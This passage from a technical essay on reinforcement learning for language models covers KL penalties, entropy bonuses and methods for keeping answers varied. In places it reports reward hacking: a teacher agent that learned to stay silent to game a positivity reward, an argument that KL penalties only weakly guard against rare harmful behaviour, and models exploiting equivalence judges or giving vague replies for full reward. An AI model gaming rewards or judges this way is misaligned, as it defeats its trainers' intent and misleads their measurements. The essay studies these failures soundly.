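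The last term weights each meaning by its probability under the policy. A further split separates wording from tokenization. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, Shen and Shu, 2026) applies the same identity to AI agents, whose outputs can differ in form and still trigger the same action. For example, a JSON object and a function call may run the same database query.

None of these terms can be negative, so a cap on the total also caps the divergence over meanings. But a model can reach the cap by changing only its wording. Suppose training makes the model in the Paris example phrase every "Paris" answer as "The capital is Paris" and leaves "Lyon" at 0.1. The probability of that phrasing rises from 0.2 to 0.9, so the divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.2) = 1.95 bits, all from wording. Now suppose "Lyon" rises from 0.1 to 0.8 instead, and the other responses shrink in proportion. The divergence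 is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.9) = 1.97 bits, all from meaning. The penalty is almost the same for a harmless change of style as for a switch to mostly wrong answers.

### The best policy under the penalty

As with the entropy bonus, the objective equals a constant minus β KL(p‖p\*), so the best policy is p\* itself. The only change is that the reference policy now appears as a factor:

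p\*(y) = q(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* interprets the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence.

If the reward depends only on meaning, changing the wording within a meaning can add to the penalty but never to the reward. The best policy therefore keeps the reference policy's wording within each meaning, and

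probability of m ∝ q(m) × e^(r(m)/β).

The number of phrasings an answer has matters a lot under an entropy bonus, but it has no separate effect under a KL penalty. An answer with 1,000 phrasings has no advantage over one with 10 if the reference policy gives both the same total probability.

In the Paris example, let "Paris" earn a reward of 1 and "Lyon" 0, with β = 0.5. The odds of "Paris" rise from 9 to 9 × e², or 66.5, so its probability goes from 0.9 to 0.985. Semantic entropy falls from 0.469 bits to 0.111. The three strings in the "Paris" class keep their shares of 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9, so the entropy of wording within the class stays at 1.530 bits.

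With a pass-or-fail reward and a very small β, p\* is close to the reference policy restricted to correct outputs. Sampling from the reference policy and discarding the wrong answers would give that distribution without any training. In theory, then, RLVR with a weak KL penalty removes mistakes without changing the relative probabilities of correct outputs.

Actual runs can lose much more variety, for several reasons. Some runs, including the main ones by Cui and colleagues, use no KL penalty. Rewarding only the final answer can also favour some wordings, if they lead to the right answer more often. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) also notes that PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms only approximate the objective.

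### An entropy bonus as a KL penalty

If there are K possible outputs and u gives each a probability of 1/K, then

KL(p‖u) = log K − H(p).

Rewarding entropy is therefore the same, up to a constant, as penalising divergence from a uniform reference. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use a more general identity:

−KL(p‖q) = H(p) + expected value of log q(y).

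So a KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a reward for outputs that are likely under the reference policy.

For responses of a fixed length, the uniform reference is a model that picks every token uniformly at random. When length varies, the KL divergence from this model is log V times the expected length, minus the sequence entropy, where V is the vocabulary size. A KL penalty towards this model would therefore also penalize length, by log V per token, or 11.5 nats with a vocabulary of 100,000. The usual code for an entropy bonus doesn't add this length penalty, because it treats the length as a constant.

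The choice of reference matters most for nonsense tokens. In the earlier example, a model that is certain of its next token moves 1% of the probability to 100,000 others, spread evenly. Its entropy rises by 0.25 bits, which an entropy bonus rewards. If a sensible reference policy gives those tokens a combined probability of one in a million, also spread evenly, the same move adds 0.12 bits of KL divergence, which a KL penalty discourages. This is why a KL penalty doesn't cause the entropy explosions that Jiang and colleagues saw with an entropy bonus.

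### The price of a rare output

If the reference policy produces some kind of output with probability ε, the smallest KL divergence that makes that kind of output certain is log(1/ε). A policy reaches this minimum by removing all other outputs and keeping the relative probabilities of those that remain, so each becomes 1/ε times as probable. For a one-in-a-million kind of output, the divergence is 13.8 nats, or 0.007 nats per token over a 2,000-token response, which would look negligible in a training log.

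Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million output to 1 adds 13.8 nats of KL divergence, and raising it to one half adds 6.2. A cap of 10 nats allows a kind of output with an original probability of one in a trillion to occur about 39% of the time. With β = 0.001, a commonly used value, a 13.8-nat change reduces the objective by only 0.014, so any larger gain in reward outweighs it. The penalty is also averaged over prompts, so making this change on one prompt in a hundred raises the average by only 0.14 nats.

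Reinforcement learning depends on being able to change a model's behaviour substantially with only a small KL divergence. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts can learn to solve it every time with a divergence of 6.9 nats from the original model. An equally small divergence can make rare bad behaviour consistent, if the reward happens to favour it.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that a KL penalty is an unreliable safeguard. The reference policy is usually a model trained to predict what people write. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model can't rule out behaviour those people would never choose, so it gives that behaviour some probability. Reinforcement learning can then make that behaviour more likely.

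Their proof uses an idealised Bayesian predictor that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, and more to those with shorter programs. One hypothesis is that people will act as usual until some event E, and will then do whatever maximises the reward. Until E happens, this fits the data exactly as well as the hypothesis that people will always act as usual, so no amount of data from before E changes their relative weights. If describing the switch makes the program 20 bits longer, the first hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the second. Once E has happened, a policy can therefore switch to maximising the reward while adding at most about 20 bits, or 14 nats, to its KL divergence from the predictor. This bound doesn't grow with the amount of training data or with how long the policy goes on maximising the reward.

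More data helps a little, because it leaves fewer simple events that have never happened. But Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

In their experiment, an agent built on the Mixtral base model played a teacher in a text conversation, and the same base model, without further training, wrote the student's lines. The reward was how positive the student sounded. The agent had a built-in limit on the total KL divergence for each 256-token conversation, because a fixed penalty per token was either outweighed by the reward or so strong that the agent never learned.

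With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After that, the base model also predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no divergence. With a budget of 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less reliably. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching above the trained agent's in 89% of comparisons at 20 nats and 85% at 10 nats.

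A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher repeatedly ignores the student in even that share of real conversations, so the agent is probably further from human behaviour than from the base model. But this is a guess about real teachers, and the experiment covers only a few runs of one task. They acknowledge that it doesn't test whether reward-maximising behaviour is simple in general. The evidence is much stronger that switching to a simple pattern uses little of the KL budget.

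*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves that the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to response length if the policy keeps deviating at a constant fraction of positions. Suppose a new habit requires a token with a reference probability of one half at every tenth position. Over 2,000 tokens, that adds 200 × 0.69 = 139 nats. The teacher's silence added little KL divergence because the reference policy assigned the pattern high probability after a few turns. A KL penalty is a much better guard against behaviour that remains unlikely under the reference policy.

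For this reason, Cohen and colleagues recommend tracking total divergence instead of divergence per token. When they lengthened the conversations and kept the total budget fixed, the average divergence per token fell, but silence became no less frequent with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

They don't recommend abandoning KL divergence, because keeping it finite ensures that any output with zero probability under the reference policy still has zero probability after training. Total variation distance, another common measure, doesn't have this property. Maximising reward under a limit on total variation distance raises the probability only of reward-maximising actions, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. They propose changing the reference policy to a pessimistic one that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis gives it. The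 agent asks for help with the remaining probability. When they proposed this, nobody had a practical way to build such a model.

A penalty also acts only on the prompts used in training. Mu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter web agent with a KL penalty, then reversed the order of the fields in its description of each web page. The best action in every situation stayed the same, but the agent's success rate fell from 85.0% to 19.2%. Its average divergence from the optimal policy, scaled by the penalty coefficient, rose from 0.015 to 0.484. A small divergence on the training prompts is therefore weak evidence about how the model will behave when the same task is presented differently.

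### What the code computes

By the chain rule over positions, sequence-level KL is the expected sum of the per-token divergences along the policy's own rollouts. Computing each of these exactly takes two full distributions over the vocabulary, so most training code estimates it from the one token that the policy sampled. If that token has probability p under the policy and q under the reference policy, there are three common estimators. The table applies them to the earlier pair of distributions, (0.9, 0.1) for the policy and (0.5, 0.5) for the reference, in nats:

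| Estimator | Formula | If the likely token is sampled | If the unlikely token is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | log(p/q) | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 |
| K2 | ½ [log(p/q)]² | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 |
| K3 | q/p − 1 + log(p/q) | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 |

The true divergence is 0.368, so K1 and K3 are right on average and K2 is too low. Many trainers use K3 because it is never negative and varies less than K1 when the two policies are similar.

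An estimator that is right on average can still push the model in the wrong direction. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found this problem in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO. The result depends on where the code puts the estimate. It can subtract the estimate from the reward, as a plain number, or add it to the loss and differentiate it. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares four combinations, using Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems:

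| Combination | Expected gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Wrong | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | That of the reversed divergence at each token | Stable |

Putting the k1 estimator of KL directly in the loss adds only noise to the gradient, as does the surprise-only version of the entropy bonus. A trainer could therefore set a large β and the penalty would still not constrain the model.

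GRPO uses k3 in the loss. The gradient of k3 at each token is that of KL(q‖p) instead of KL(p‖q), and the two gradients differ greatly when the policy has nearly collapsed. Suppose the reference policy q gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, and the policy p gives one of them 0.999. The gradient with respect to the gap between the two tokens' logits is 0.007 for KL(p‖q) and 0.499 for KL(q‖p), about 70 times as large. The reversed divergence therefore protects rare tokens more strongly.

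It also leads to a different optimum, which Tang and Munos give as

p(y) = β q(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a question with a single token, and the reference policy is right half the time. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and β = 0.1, the intended penalty leaves a 0.0045% chance of a wrong answer. The reversed one leaves 4.75%. For longer responses, K3 in the loss doesn't correspond to any divergence between whole sequences, because it combines the reversed divergence at each token with prefixes sampled from the policy.

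Code that handles each token separately also leaves out a token's effect on later divergence, just as the usual entropy bonus leaves out its effect on later entropy. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, derive the missing term for a method that adjusts a model's hidden states at each position. They prove that this term shrinks with the square of the later adjustments, while the rest of the gradient shrinks in proportion to the current adjustment. The omission therefore matters little near the reference policy but can matter a great deal far from it.

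Tang and Munos's experiments fit this pattern. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on maths with β = 0.001, K3 in the loss and a correct token-level gradient gave similar rewards for a given divergence. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, so that the two policies started far apart. K3 in the loss did little to reduce the intended divergence. The correct token-level gradient reduced it, and the full sequence-level gradient reduced it faster.

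*A Comedy of Estimators* reports a larger practical difference in ordinary maths training. With β = 0.05, Qwen scored an average of 6% higher on maths tests and 19% higher on science tests, in relative terms, when trained with K1 in the reward rather than K3 in the loss. Llama scored 16% and 4% higher. The policy trained with K1 in the reward had lower entropy, as the comparison of the two gradients would suggest, so its better scores didn't come from preserving more randomness.

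Smaller values of β generally gave better scores, and on a code-reasoning task a Qwen3 model did best with no penalty. But when the rollouts came from an outdated copy of the policy, as happens when sampling and training run in parallel, training was unstable without a penalty. Adding either K1 to the reward or K3 to the loss stabilised it.

### Does the objective itself cause collapse?

Even a perfect implementation may not preserve variety, according to GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. They compare the probabilities of two outputs, a and b, at the optimum:

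log [p\*(a)/p\*(b)] = log [q(a)/q(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β.

With β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio of two answers' probabilities by e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³. If a reward model scores two good answers at 0.8 and 0.9, the optimal policy practically never gives the first one. When the rewards are equal, the ratio stays as it was in the reference policy, whatever the value of β, so an answer that starts out 15 times less likely than an equally correct one stays 15 times less likely. This also holds for the reversed divergence.

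When the rarer of two answers has the higher reward, β determines which one the policy prefers. In one simulation, the two best outputs had a reward of 0.75 with a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference policy, and a reward of 1 with a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the preference switches when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log-probability, which is 0.25/1.90, or 0.132. In the simulation, it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

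The word "collapse" fits the case of unequal rewards well. With equal rewards, the optimum only keeps the reference policy's imbalance. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward output to have a high probability. That aim is sensible when searching for new drugs or proofs, but it requires the objective to create variety that the original model didn't have.

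In their simplest experiment, they rewarded Qwen2.5 3B equally for writing "1" or "2" and repeated the training with several values of β. All but one of the runs with an ordinary penalty ended up giving a single answer. In most of them it was "1", the more likely answer under the original model, which implies that a few ended on "2". The formula doesn't explain those few, because the optimum should have kept the original ratio. Chance is a more likely cause. If early batches happen to contain more of one answer, training reinforces it, and a weak penalty does little to restore the balance.

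Others disagree about what the penalty does. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, and treats the KL penalty as a way to counteract it that needs careful tuning. Juneja and colleagues say that the penalty prevents collapse because every output keeps a probability above zero. The optimum does have this property, but an output with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will in practice never be sampled.

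GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good output z that is most likely under the reference policy. It then gives every good output y a reward of

r(z) + β log [q(z)/q(y)].

The added term exactly cancels the reference policy's preferences, so all good outputs are equally likely at the optimum. In the "1 or 2" task, many runs then gave both answers about equally often. They also trained Qwen3 1.7B on open-ended chat prompts, with these results:

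| Training | Score from a separate reward model | Variety of word sequences | Variety of meaning | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| MARA | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, reversed divergence | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA increased the variety of word sequences, but its answers were no more varied in meaning than GRPO's, as measured by comparing embeddings of the answers. The number of distinct answers rose, though for the ordinary version of MARA the difference from GRPO was smaller than the standard errors of about 0.25.

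This mixed result makes sense because MARA makes good token sequences equally likely, rather than good meanings. An answer that can be phrased in more ways therefore gets more probability, as it does with an entropy bonus. The KL penalty had protected against this effect, but MARA removes that protection by cancelling the reference policy's preferences.

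## Can training act on entropy over meanings directly?

MARA favours answers with many phrasings because it works on token sequences. A bonus on semantic entropy would avoid this. In principle, the trainer only has to add one term to each rollout's reward,

−β log p(m),

where p(m) is the probability of the rollout's meaning class. If the code treats this term as a plain number, its expected gradient is exactly that of β times semantic entropy. In the Paris example, any rollout that means "Paris" has a surprise of 0.15 bits, whatever its wording, and "Lyon" has 3.32 bits. The best policy gives each meaning a probability proportional to e^(r(m)/β), so the number of phrasings no longer matters.

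The trainer has to estimate p(m) by sampling a group of rollouts and judging which ones mean the same thing. The bonus is largest for rare meanings, which are often wrong. If a question has one right answer with a reward of 1 and 100 wrong ones with a reward of 0, the best policy at β = 0.2 is right only 60% of the time. Researchers have tried several ways around these difficulties, most of which act on a distribution other than p(m).

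### Correct sequences and correct outcomes

VEPO, Fu and colleagues' method for rewarding effective entropy, sums only over correct token sequences, so it avoids rewarding wrong answers. However, it still counts paraphrases of the same solution separately. For β up to 1, the best policy makes all correct sequences equally likely, so solution methods that can be phrased in more ways get more probability.

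The formula also gives rare methods little extra weight. Suppose one correct response has a surprise of 200 nats, and another uses a method that is ten times rarer but is otherwise just as predictable. The second has a surprise of 202.3 nats, so its weight in the update is only 1.2% higher.

Even so, VEPO increased the variety of methods. Fu and colleagues took 441 problems from MATH500 that two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained with GRPO and one with VEPO, had each solved at least 8 times in 32 attempts. They drew 8 correct solutions per model for each problem, removed the final answers and clustered the reasoning by embedding. They set the clustering threshold using pairs of solutions that two annotators had labelled as using the same strategy or different ones, without knowing which model wrote them. The VEPO model used 2.68 strategies per problem and the GRPO model 2.31 (95% interval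 for the difference 0.24 to 0.50). Higher accuracy can't explain the difference, because both models contributed the same number of correct solutions. Matching the solutions by length barely changed it.

The cause of the extra variety is less clear, because the test didn't include a model trained with an ordinary entropy bonus or a control version of VEPO that gives every correct response the same weight. That control achieved 1.0 of VEPO's 2.2-point gain in accuracy, so some of the extra variety may also come from rewarding correct answers more strongly, regardless of how surprising they are.

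*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* comes closer to acting on meanings. An outcome here is whatever the checker evaluates, such as a causal graph, and many token sequences can express the same outcome. Under the ordinary policy gradient with a separate score for each outcome, the log-ratio of the probabilities of outcomes i and j changes at the rate

p(i) A(i) − p(j) A(j),

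where A is the advantage. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, and the remaining 0.2 is on wrong answers. Both correct answers have an advantage of 0.2, so the rate is 0.12 − 0.04 = 0.08, and the more common one pulls ahead. The paper calls collapse inevitable, which seems too strong for equally good answers. As the wrong answers disappear, the advantage of the right ones approaches zero and the drift slows down.

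The proposed remedy divides each reward by the probability of its outcome, r(o)/p(o). Training then converges to outcome probabilities proportional to reward, regardless of how many ways each outcome can be written. The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates p(o) as the outcome's share of the sampled group and sets a minimum on this estimate to prevent extreme rewards.

Suppose four of eight rollouts give a correct answer A, one gives a different correct answer B, and three are wrong. GRPO gives all five correct rollouts an advantage of 0.77. Without the minimum, IPS-GRPO scales the rewards to 2 for A, 8 for B and 0 for the wrong answers, so the advantages are 0, 2.45 and −0.82.

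If only one outcome is correct, the scaling multiplies every non-zero reward by the same factor, and GRPO's normalisation cancels it. The method therefore does nothing to preserve different approaches to a maths problem with a single right answer. To preserve them, the trainer would have to treat each approach as a separate outcome and find a judge to tell them apart.

The main test used Gemma 3 4B on puzzles with complete lists of valid answers. A program recognised equivalent answers, so the researchers could count exactly how many valid answers each trained model produced:

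| Puzzle | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Block structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical formulas | 9.5% | 60.7% |

A smaller experiment measured variety of outcomes separately from variety of sequences. On a grid, 35 paths led to one goal and 7 to another, and both goals gave the same reward. After training, GRPO with an entropy bonus reached the goal with 35 paths nearly every time. IPS-GRPO reached both goals about equally often, but used only a few of the paths to each.

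### Exploring above the level of tokens

A trainer can also change where the randomness enters. The model in *LaDi-RL* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) first generates a block of continuous vectors that encodes a whole line of reasoning, then writes text based on it. A diffusion model produces the block by refining random noise in about ten steps.

During training, the model samples four blocks per question and writes four texts from each. A block's reward is the average reward of its texts, and each text is compared only with the others from the same block. This reduces the chance that one badly written text counts against a good line of reasoning.

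To keep the blocks different, the sampler pushes them apart as it refines them. For two blocks at a distance d, it multiplies the difference between them by

2 (1 − d²/2σ²) e^(−d²/2σ²),

where σ is the median distance in the group. The push fades with distance and becomes a slight pull beyond about 1.4σ. LaDi-RL therefore spreads out the distribution over blocks, and needs no judge of equivalence during training. Distance between blocks is only a rough stand-in for difference in meaning.

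Kang and colleagues measured variety on coding benchmarks by having GPT-5 judge what share of the sampled lines of reasoning were distinct strategies. The share was 0.29 for the base model, 0.18 after GRPO and 0.52 after LaDi-RL. But a version with a simpler, single-step sampler scored 0.40 and solved only 44.6% of problems in 128 attempts, against 76.4% for the base model. The measure evidently counts distinct strategies even when they don't work.

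Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, keep ordinary text generation but start new rollouts partway through existing ones. Their method, DATPO, branches at the start of the sentences with the highest average token entropy. Branching at the individual tokens with the highest entropy would waste samples, because those tokens tend to cluster in short stretches of text.

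In a comparison without training, branching at sentences found a correct answer for 17.3% of problems, compared with 12.0% for branching at tokens and 10.0% for branching at random points. The embedding distance between alternative continuations was about the same for sentences (0.105) as for tokens (0.107), and lower for random points (0.080). Branching at sentences therefore seems to do better because it spreads the branches over the whole response.

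DATPO starts with a few complete rollouts per question and calculates their average reward V. It then multiplies both the maximum number of branching points and the maximum number of branches at each point by 1 − V, rounding up. Hard questions therefore get many extra rollouts, and questions that the model always answers correctly get none. Earlier runs with GRPO had suggested this design, because increasing the number of rollouts per question lowered pass@256 when the training questions were easy and raised it when they were hard.

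Sentence entropy is still an average of token entropies, so a sentence can have high entropy because of its wording alone. A separate bonus accounts for meaning. It equals α times the average embedding distance between a stretch of text and its alternatives from the same branching point. The bonus applies only to stretches that improve the estimated chance of success, and α falls from 0.2 to zero over training.

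### Choosing the order of the questions

Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025) use semantic entropy to order the training data in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*. Before training, they sample eight responses to each question, group them by final answer and compute the entropy over the groups. They train first on the low-entropy half of the questions, then on the high-entropy half. Their method, SENT, also applies a KL penalty to low-entropy tokens, with a higher coefficient where the covariance between probability and advantage is high.

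SENT's objective doesn't include semantic entropy, so nothing in the method directly stops it from falling. The ordering seems to improve accuracy, though. Averaged over six maths benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.4% with GRPO alone, 42.1% with the ordering added, 43.3% with the token penalties instead, and 43.8% with both. The ordering therefore added 6.7 points to plain GRPO but only 0.5 points when the penalties were already in place.

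The table compares these methods with GRPO. "Several attempts" means that at least one sample was correct out of a set of 8 to 128, with the size depending on the study. All rows except the code row are averages over maths benchmarks.

| Method and model | One attempt: GRPO | One attempt: new method | Several attempts: GRPO | Several attempts: new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 48.4% | 50.6% | 70.1% | 71.6% |
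| VEPO, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 58.9% | 61.1% | 77.2% | 78.5% |
| LaDi-RL, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 37.7% | 43.5% | – | – |
| LaDi-RL, Qwen3 8B, code | 67.7% | 77.1% | 73.2% | 86.1% |
| DATPO, Qwen2.5 3B | 20.7% | 22.4% | 48.2% | 54.9% |
| DATPO, Qwen3 4B | 30.1% | 31.3% | 58.3% | 60.4% |
| SENT, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 34.9% | 44.0% | 61.6% | 68.6% |

The largest gains in maths came against weak baselines. VEPO, LaDi-RL and SENT were tested on the same six maths benchmarks and some of the same models, but LaDi-RL and SENT both scored below the GRPO results that Fu and colleagues report for those models. Response length is a likely reason, since Fu and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens in training, Cao and colleagues allowed 2,048, and LaDi-RL's blocks encode reasoning that usually takes fewer than 1,000 tokens.

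In the SENT experiments, the model scored 37.8% before training and lower after GRPO. LaDi-RL's maths model already scored 41.0% before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning accounts for only 2.4 points of the model's 5.7-point lead over GRPO.

The evidence that models trained with DATPO and SENT produce more varied solutions is indirect, because it comes from their success rate over several attempts. That rate can rise without the model using any new solution methods. If a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt goes from 1% to 2%, its chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts goes from 47% to 73%.

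### Rewarding agreement

Without an answer key, a trainer can reward low semantic entropy instead of correctness. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, do this with a method called EMPO. It samples several responses, clusters them by meaning, and rewards each response by the fraction of the sample in its cluster. If eight responses fall into clusters of 5, 2 and 1, the rewards are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the advantages are 0.76, −1.07 and −1.68.

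The average reward is the sum of the squared shares, which estimates how often two samples mean the same thing. EMPO therefore minimises semantic entropy only approximately, but both objectives are optimal when every response has the same meaning. For maths, the software extracts and compares final answers, so the reward doesn't depend on how the model reaches them. For free-form questions, a small entailment model groups the responses, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). The survey contrasts EMPO with SEED-GRPO, which keeps the checker's rewards and uses semantic entropy only to adjust the advantages.

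EMPO raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math 7B on maths benchmarks from 30.7% to 48.1%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, from 32.1% to 50.1%. Both gains are over the untrained models. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as competitive with supervised training, and attribute them to more consistent use of reasoning that the models had already learned. This fits the earlier argument that minimising entropy helps when the most common answer is usually right.

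### The costs of measuring meaning

Methods that compare meanings need several sampled answers to each question. EMPO uses 7 for maths and 12 for other reasoning. Small groups of samples give poor estimates. In IPS-GRPO, a group of four can't show that an outcome's probability, p(o), is below 25%, and on the causal puzzles, training with groups of four found only 17.6% of the valid answers. Groups of 16 found 33% to 44%, depending on the minimum value set for p(o), but larger groups did no better. DATPO also needs an extra embedding model, and LaDi-RL needs a separate training stage to build its latent blocks.

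VEPO needs less compute because it doesn't compare meanings. It added 9.8% overhead to each training step, but reached GRPO's final accuracy in 80% to 86% of GRPO's training time.

Rewarding variety can also pull against accuracy. Yu and colleagues tested this with DATPO on MATH500:

| Diversity bonus | One attempt | Eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 81.4% |
| Successful stretches only, fading to zero | 63.5% | 81.7% |
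| All stretches, fading to zero | 61.6% | 81.3% |
| Successful stretches only, constant | 61.5% | 82.0% |

The differences are small, but they suggest that a bonus for variety should depend on success and fade as training goes on.

More seriously, the model may learn to exploit the judge of equivalence. With EMPO, a model could give the same vague reply every time and get the full reward. Zhang and colleagues warn that a model might also become confident in a common wrong answer without reasoning carefully. To guard against this, they skip questions whose semantic entropy is very high or very low. This limits overconfidence, but if six of eight responses share the same mistake, the question's entropy could still fall between the thresholds, and training would then reinforce the mistake.

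When the reward favours variety, the model can gain by making equivalent answers look different. In the functional-entropy experiments, the language-model judge put some programs that behaved identically into different groups. Suppose a trainer used such a judge with IPS-GRPO, and the judge put one of eight equivalent, correct programs in a group of its own. That program would get an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven would each get −0.38. Training would reinforce whatever feature caused the judge's error, even if it was only an unusual layout.

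Checking correctness first, as VEPO does, limits the damage but relies on the answer checker. When Fu and colleagues retrained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a checker that randomly accepted 10% of wrong answers, VEPO's accuracy fell from 50.6% to 48.8%, still 2 points ahead of GRPO. This is a mild test, because random errors give the model no consistent flaw to exploit.

A correct final answer can also come from bad reasoning. In a blinded audit, about 7% of the correct answers from each model, GRPO and VEPO, had logically unsound solutions. VEPO's rate was no higher, so there was no sign that VEPO had gained variety by rewarding faulty reasoning.

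The safest judge is an exact program, like the one for the puzzles, but few tasks can be judged that way. For other tasks, a trainer can at least keep the judge that measures variety out of the reward. Fu and colleagues used their clustering only after training, and Kang and colleagues used GPT-5 only after training, so neither trained model could learn to exploit the judge that assessed it.
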